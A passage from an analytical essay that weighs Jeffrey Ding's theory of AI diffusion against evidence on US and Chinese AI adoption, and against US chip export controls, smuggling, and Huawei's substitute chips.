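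The skills needed to adopt AI may also be changing. Ding agreed in the EIG interview that adoption could come to depend partly on creativity or clear communication, especially as people work with AI agents. He still emphasises engineering because engineers turn good practice into standard methods that others can follow. But if a shop manager can set up an AI system by describing the task in plain language, the number of universities with AI researchers will be a weaker guide to how fast a country can spread AI.

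Ding also identifies barriers in China that have less to do with skills. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, he describes state-owned enterprises that are reluctant to give their data to outside cloud companies, and internet controls that make it hard for small firms to use foreign services. Censorship rules are hard to reconcile with models that will write about any subject a user raises. A Chinese technology outlet that Ding cites found that many companies did not really use large models, partly because adapting them to an industry took expensive labour and the results were often poor.

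In his essay for the Foreign Policy Research Institute, Ding concludes that Washington should worry much less about China overtaking it in foundational technologies and pay more attention to the dangers of China as a "peaking power" that faces a long economic slowdown. Data from 2015 to 2021 can support the claim that China had a diffusion deficit then, but they are a weak basis for advice about the late 2020s.

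### Who is spreading AI faster now?

China looks stronger on newer measures. Ding had listed industrial robots among the technologies that Chinese firms were slow to adopt, but in 2024 China installed about 295,000 of them, according to the International Federation of Robotics. That was more than half the world total and over eight times the American number. But China has several times as many factory workers as the United States, so the difference per worker is far smaller.

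China also leads in a widely quoted comparison of the use of generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025), an economic simulation of the two countries, puts the share of organisations using it at about 83 percent in China and 65 percent in the United States. The percentages match a 2024 survey of business decision-makers by the software company SAS. In that survey, however, the United States led in full implementation, with 24 percent of organisations compared with 19 percent in China.

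Estimates of AI adoption depend heavily on the survey question. In August 2025, just under 10 percent of American firms surveyed by the US Census Bureau said they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. That question is narrower than asking whether anyone in the organisation used AI, and the survey covers the small businesses that make up most of the country's firms. To say which country is ahead, researchers would need to put the same question to similar firms in both.

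China's government has set national targets for AI adoption. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" plan to bring AI into six broad areas, including industry, scientific research and public administration. Under the plan, adoption of AI agents and a new generation of smart devices should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Two months before the plan was issued, China's official internet information centre counted 515 million people using generative AI, more than a third of the population.

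Ding's theory is about productivity, which rises when a factory uses AI to cut its defect rate or an insurer reorganises how it handles claims. Neither the target nor the user count measures such changes. A person who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts as a user, and a phone with a built-in assistant counts as a smart device. Local officials with a percentage to reach have a reason to count any use. China Media Project, a group that studies the Chinese press, reports a speech in China warning that media coverage, investment and government initiatives had distorted the picture of the country's AI progress.

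The plan could still work. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard describe China's approach as "diffusion-forward". The Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* presents their argument that the American idea of a race has obscured what the two countries are competing over. If they are right, China's government has done something close to what Ding advises, while the US government has focused on the frontier.

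Ding doubts that central direction is the best way to build the necessary skills. China's education ministry approved an AI degree in 2018 and universities across the country quickly adopted it, whereas American universities could each decide whether to create a new department or add AI to existing courses. Ding told EIG that this flexibility is an American advantage, and that Japan's ministry had made a similar mistake with software engineering. But a government can speed up adoption by ordering state firms and public services to use a technology, and the Japanese case provides little evidence about that.

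Ding still thinks the United States is ahead. He repeated in ChinAI in 2026 that cloud adoption among Chinese businesses was half the American rate, and cloud services are one of the main ways firms obtain AI. Chinese companies also have only roughly a tenth of the world's compute, compared with 70 percent for American firms, according to an estimate in Foreign Affairs. This limits how many users Chinese companies can serve. The United States probably has the better foundations for using AI productively, while China may have caught up or moved ahead in the number of organisations trying it. None of these figures shows which country's firms are gaining more productivity from AI.

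### Chinese models abroad

Several Chinese companies release models with open weights, which anyone can download, modify and run, and these models have spread well beyond China. Ding points out in ChinAI that Perplexity, an American AI company, lets subscribers use Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Perplexity previously offered a version of DeepSeek's R1 further trained to remove Chinese censorship.

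Diffusion capacity concerns use at home, so American firms' use of Chinese models doesn't show that China is succeeding in the diffusion marathon. When an American firm builds a product on a Chinese model, the productivity gain is mostly American, just as Britain's early machine tools eventually helped American industry more. China may gain prestige, influence over technical standards, and developers who are used to its models. Kahl and Mitre treat the contest to shape the world's AI systems as a separate race from the one to bring AI into the economy. China could do well in the first while many of its own small firms still make little use of AI.

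## Do chip export controls target the wrong thing?

The United States tries to slow Chinese AI mainly through export controls on advanced chips. Ding thinks this policy rests on a mistaken idea of what the two countries are competing for. Whether he is right depends on what the controls are meant to achieve, and on whether a chip shortage hurts only the laboratories that train new models or also the firms that want to use them.

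### The controls since 2022

The October 2022 rules restricted chips above certain limits on total processing power and on the speed of data transfer between chips. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, responded with the H800, a weakened version of its H100 that stayed within the limits, as Gregory Allen of the think tank CSIS told the House science committee. The US government tightened the rules in late 2023. In April 2025 it halted sales of the H20, another chip Nvidia had designed to comply, then let them resume three months later, according to *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* (Becher 2025).

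The US loosened its policy further in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). But Beijing restricted imports of the H200 to reduce China's dependence on American technology. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November 2026 about 600,000 of the chips were in Hong Kong awaiting Beijing's approval. That month Nvidia said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

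Chinese companies that could not buy certain chips could still rent them in data centres abroad. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this, according to the Commerce Department's export control bureau (BIS, 2026). Exporters now need a licence if they know their chips will go into a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with computing above a set threshold. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold in the department's own units, which is equivalent to roughly 760 H200s. The rule also requires licences for exports to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned customers.

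The direction of policy was still uncertain in early December. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said in late November that older Nvidia chips needed no further restrictions, according to ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). But Congress was moving toward tighter controls. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) expected it to pass three measures by the end of the year. One would write the restrictions on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months, and another would tighten controls on chipmaking machines.

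The November rule also repealed most of the "AI Diffusion Rule" of January 2025, which the Trump administration had declined to enforce. That rule set up a worldwide licensing system for exports of advanced chips and some model weights, the numbers that encode what a trained model has learned. Despite its name, it had nothing to do with Ding's concept. Culbreth (2026) points out in *The Need for Consumer-Focused Domestic AI Diffusion* that much of the American debate about AI diffusion concerns the spread of AI between countries, whereas Ding means adoption within one.

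### What Ding says about chips

In *The Innovation Fallacy*, a *Foreign Affairs* essay adapted from the book, Ding (2024) argues that no country can monopolise a foundational technology, that the controls are meant to secure a lead in innovation, and that Washington should concentrate on adoption at home. A reader can accept any one of these claims without the others.

Ding bases the claim about monopoly on past industrial revolutions, and concludes that the United States cannot feasibly cut China off from AI. There is some historical support for this, since Britain banned the export of much of its textile machinery until 1843, and emigrants and smugglers carried the designs abroad anyway. But a good workshop could copy a spinning machine, while only a handful of companies can make an advanced AI chip. A government may be able to withhold such a product for much longer than it could keep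 an idea secret, and it could slow a rival without cutting it off.

The claim that the controls target innovation fits them as Washington first conceived them. Ding writes of chips "for training large models" and groups the controls with visa denials as attempts to keep innovations from leaking to China. Transformer likewise describes a strategy of using chips as a chokepoint to keep China from reaching AGI first. But the controls can have effects beyond those officials had in mind, because the same chips can also run finished models.

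The United States could put adoption first and still keep the controls, unless the two compete for the same resources. On a 2024 podcast from ITIF, a technology policy think tank, Ding suggested that they do, complaining that the Commerce Department was more focused on preparing the next round of controls than on building a technical workforce. His claim about officials' attention is plausible, but he offered no evidence that lifting controls would lead to more training.

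In his interview with EIG that December, Ding criticised both parties for building a "Fortress America" when the country should "run faster", but he called the Biden administration's "small yard, high fence" approach of strict limits on a few sensitive technologies really useful. He also objected that controls without loopholes might hinder China's overall growth, and that a weak China could be more dangerous than a stable one. This objection depends on chips mattering to the whole Chinese economy, which is hard to reconcile with treating the controls as a contest over innovation alone.

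Ding was more specific in April 2025, when he said that many Chinese companies would rather use Nvidia chips for inference as well as training, and that the controls had removed Huawei's biggest competitor in China (Wang, 2025, *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*). Huawei could then reinvest its earnings in better chips. In an interview a year earlier, he had proposed that the government consider helping American chip companies with their lost sales (Ke, 2024, *Unveiling Misconceptions and Strategic Insights in the US-China AI Competition*). That proposal assumes that the controls stay in place. RAND's summary of his 2025 paper does not mention chips. In these interviews and the essay, Ding objects to making controls the centre of AI policy but does not call for their repeal.

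### Chips also run models

The main reply to Ding is that a chip shortage can slow diffusion itself, just as a shortage of generators would have slowed the electrification of factories even in a country with plenty of electricians. Training a model takes a lot of computing for a limited time, but inference takes some every time anyone uses the model, so the need for chips grows with adoption.

In May 2025 Wang Qi, a vice-president at Tencent's cloud computing unit, called limited computing resources the most severe problem. He said tighter American controls would widen the gap in AI adoption between the United States and China in the short term, according to CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*. Cloud companies sell computing and want the controls lifted, so they have a reason to stress the damage. Still, Wang was describing harm to adoption, which Ding does not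 consider in his essay.

The following example uses invented numbers and assumes that a country's benefit from AI equals the quality of its models multiplied by the share of its firms that adopt them.

| | Model quality | Share of firms adopting | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1.1 | 20% | 0.22 |
| Country B with enough chips | 0.9 | 40% | 0.36 |
| Country B with a chip shortage | 0.9 | 22% | 0.198 |

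With enough chips, country B gains more from AI than country A despite having worse models, as Ding's theory would suggest. If A's only option were to make B's models worse, it would have to lower their quality from 0.9 to 0.55 for the two countries to gain equally. A chip shortage that limits B's adoption to 22 percent puts A ahead even if the quality of B's models stays at 0.9.

The example works only if chips are what limits adoption. If country B had only enough engineers for 20 percent of its firms to use AI, a chip shortage that capped adoption at 22 percent would make no difference. So if Ding is right that China lacks the skills to spread AI, the controls slow its adoption less than this reply suggests. More efficient models would also weaken the effect, because the same chips could serve more users. Georgetown Law's *Diffuse and Democratize* argues that, as AI develops, control over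 compute becomes crucial if bottlenecks persist, but the ability to integrate AI matters more than stockpiles of chips if those bottlenecks ease.

### Are chips strategic by Ding's own test?

In 2021, before the chip controls began, Ding and Allan Dafoe published "The Logic of Strategic Assets", a paper on which technologies deserve special treatment from governments. They argue that an asset is strategic when it is important to a country's rivalry with others and when firms or military organisations, left to themselves, would not manage it in the national interest.

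The paper gives three reasons this can happen. High entry costs and accumulated advantages may make it hard for latecomers to catch up. The asset may benefit many other industries, so its makers capture only part of its value. Or a country may depend on foreign suppliers who could cut it off.

Advanced AI chips seem to meet the test on all three grounds. They are extremely hard to manufacture, they support AI use in many industries, and China has relied heavily on a foreign supplier. Private and national interests also differ, because Nvidia earns money from each sale to China but does not bear any resulting harm to American security. The paper's framework therefore gives Washington a reason to intervene in the chip trade, but it does not show that denying chips to a rival is the right intervention. China can apply the same reasoning, and its dependence on Nvidia gives its government a strong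 motive to pay for substitutes, even poor ones.

### What has happened under the controls

China remains far behind in the supply of computing power. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes, very generously, that Huawei makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Even then, their combined computing power would fall from about 5 percent of Nvidia's output in 2025 to 2 percent in 2027, because Nvidia is improving its chips and making more of them. In June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute said Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027.

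Spending explains part of the gap in compute. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* reports that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to invest just over $53 billion across three years. But Chinese companies might spend more if they could buy better chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's chief executive, said in 2024 that the problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money.

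Estimates of China's chipmaking capacity vary more. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of processor dies a year for Huawei if it devoted all of its advanced capacity to them. But a die is only the bare piece of silicon, and a finished AI chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which is scarce worldwide and subject to separate American controls. China could therefore make plenty of dies and still be short of usable chips.

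The controls have also encouraged Chinese companies to replace American chips. Hao Chen told the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia that domestic suppliers' share of China's AI chip market rose from under 10 percent before the controls to nearly 50 percent in three years. He thinks the controls slowed China's leading laboratories but may harm American interests in the long run by pushing China to build its own technology. But a supplier's market share can rise just because a competitor has left, so the increase in domestic suppliers' share does not show that China has as much computing power as it would have had with unrestricted access to Nvidia's chips.

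Chinese models have kept improving, and more of them run on Chinese chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) reports that by October 2025, Huawei and Cambricon chips were handling inference for some strong open-weight models in China. It adds that scarcity probably encouraged some of the innovations in these models. Before launching V4, DeepSeek worked with Huawei to make the model run well on Huawei's chips. Chen says DeepSeek did not train V4 on Nvidia hardware, but Eye on China's *Where Are They Now* cites several sources suggesting that it used both Nvidia and Huawei chips. China's progress in replacing Nvidia is therefore clearer for inference than for training. Because adoption depends most on inference, the controls may slow diffusion less as China's domestic chip supply grows.

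Smuggling makes the effects of export controls harder to measure. The best-known case is Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company accused of diverting chips to China. McGuire writes that Megaspeed had no customers and very little money when it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, yet later bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips. Suppliers needed no licence because Megaspeed was formally a Singaporean company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators in December 2026 that he had not known of any diversion by Megaspeed at the time, and he did not say how many chips it had received. Without that number, an analyst cannot tell how much of China's progress came from efficient engineering and how much from banned hardware.

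Nobody can observe what China would have achieved without the controls. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, who worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, argues that the United States and China would be in a much tighter race. His interviewer suggests that the Chinese chipmaker SMIC would by now be ahead of Intel. Their argument is a fair answer to people who treat every good Chinese model as proof that the controls failed, though Chhabra is defending a policy of the administration he served in.

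The H200s held in Hong Kong complicate both sides' arguments. By late 2026, China's chip shortage was due both to American export law and to Beijing, which was keeping out chips that Washington had agreed to sell. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each, but China's government was apparently willing to accept slower growth in computing to help its own chip industry. If that continues, relaxing American controls will speed up Chinese adoption less than the inference argument implies.

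### Do the controls suit their aims?

The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) notes that January's relaxation of controls on the H200 and growing interest in Congress in restricting cloud access sent mixed signals about the United States' ultimate goal.

Ding's argument is strongest if the goal is a lasting economic lead. He argues that such a lead takes decades to build, and the evidence that the controls affect adoption covers only a few years. Wang Qi spoke of the short term, and the forecasts of a widening hardware gap run only to 2027. Chinese substitutes could weaken the effect over a longer period. A chip shortage in China also doesn't help a small manufacturer in Iowa use AI well.

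"Engines of Power" (2023), a paper by Ding and Dafoe, uses electricity to study how general-purpose technologies change armed forces. Ding recalled on the ITIF podcast that people in the late nineteenth century imagined electric rays that could sweep whole battlefields, but that electricity's main military uses were far more ordinary. Ding and Dafoe argue that the effects of such technologies are broad and slow to arrive, and that they favour the armed forces of countries with a strong civilian industry in the technology.

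On this account, chip controls could serve a military purpose in the long run, because a shortage that held back China's civilian AI industry would also weaken the base its military draws on. In the short run, though, civilian firms would probably feel a shortage before the military did, because China's government can send scarce chips to the military first. A narrow military application might also need so few chips that smugglers could supply them. In *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, Bresnick (2026) still considers the relaxation of chip controls the most worrying part of the Trump administration's shift in technology policy.

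The controls make most sense as a way to hold back China's most advanced models. Training one takes many high-end chips working together, and China finds these chips the hardest to make. Ding's theory is about long-term economic leadership, so it gives little reason to doubt that denying chips can delay a laboratory by months or years. The delay will not be permanent, and Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that hardware controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI further.

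Export controls on China also do not limit American laboratories, so the most capable systems in the world can keep advancing at the same speed. If the controls are meant to gain time to make AI safer, the United States has to use that time for safety work. Ding told EIG that managing accidents from powerful AI might require much more cooperation with China. He suggests that scientists in the two countries build working relationships now, as American and Soviet scientists did on nuclear safety, so that they can share safety techniques if they urgently need to.

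### Ding's alternatives

Ding's own proposals are almost all domestic. He recommended to Congress support for community colleges, as well as applied technology centres that would offer testing services and do applied research for industry. He also wants more money for the Manufacturing Extension Partnership, a federal programme whose specialists help smaller manufacturers adopt new technology. His other ideas include vouchers, which some countries already use, to help small firms bring in experts from leading companies, and internships that industry and universities pay for jointly, as in Canada.

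Some of this needs no new law, because the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 already authorised spending on technical training when it funded semiconductor factories. The factory money moved much faster, which Ding sees as an example of how diffusion policies struggle to win political support. His proposals follow from his historical argument about skills, but he gives little evidence of how much each programme would raise AI adoption for the money spent. Most of the programmes would also take years to have an effect.

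These policies are not a demand-side way of preventing the spread of dangerous AI. Training technicians in Iowa changes neither what China wants nor what it can buy. If anything, faster American adoption could make Chinese leaders more anxious to keep up. A demand-side measure might be a mutual agreement that lowered China's fear of falling behind. Selling China H200s so that its companies need Huawei's chips less is also closer to a demand-side measure, although Beijing's import restrictions show how easily the other government can frustrate it.

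The United States could therefore adopt Ding's programme and keep the chip controls. CSIS's *Winning the Tech Race with China Requires More than Restrictions* says that controls may buy time but cannot replace investment in education, research and talent. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Closing Window to Win* also supports pairing controls with a strategy to "run faster", though the diffusion it proposes is largely the spread of American chips and software abroad.

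Some restrictions would still work against Ding's aims. Refusing visas to Chinese graduate students reduces the supply of engineers that American firms need. Chip controls also deprive Nvidia of revenue it could have spent on research, although strong demand from elsewhere has probably made this matter less than Ding feared in 2024. Despite these problems, Congress can still fund community colleges while the Commerce Department restricts chips.
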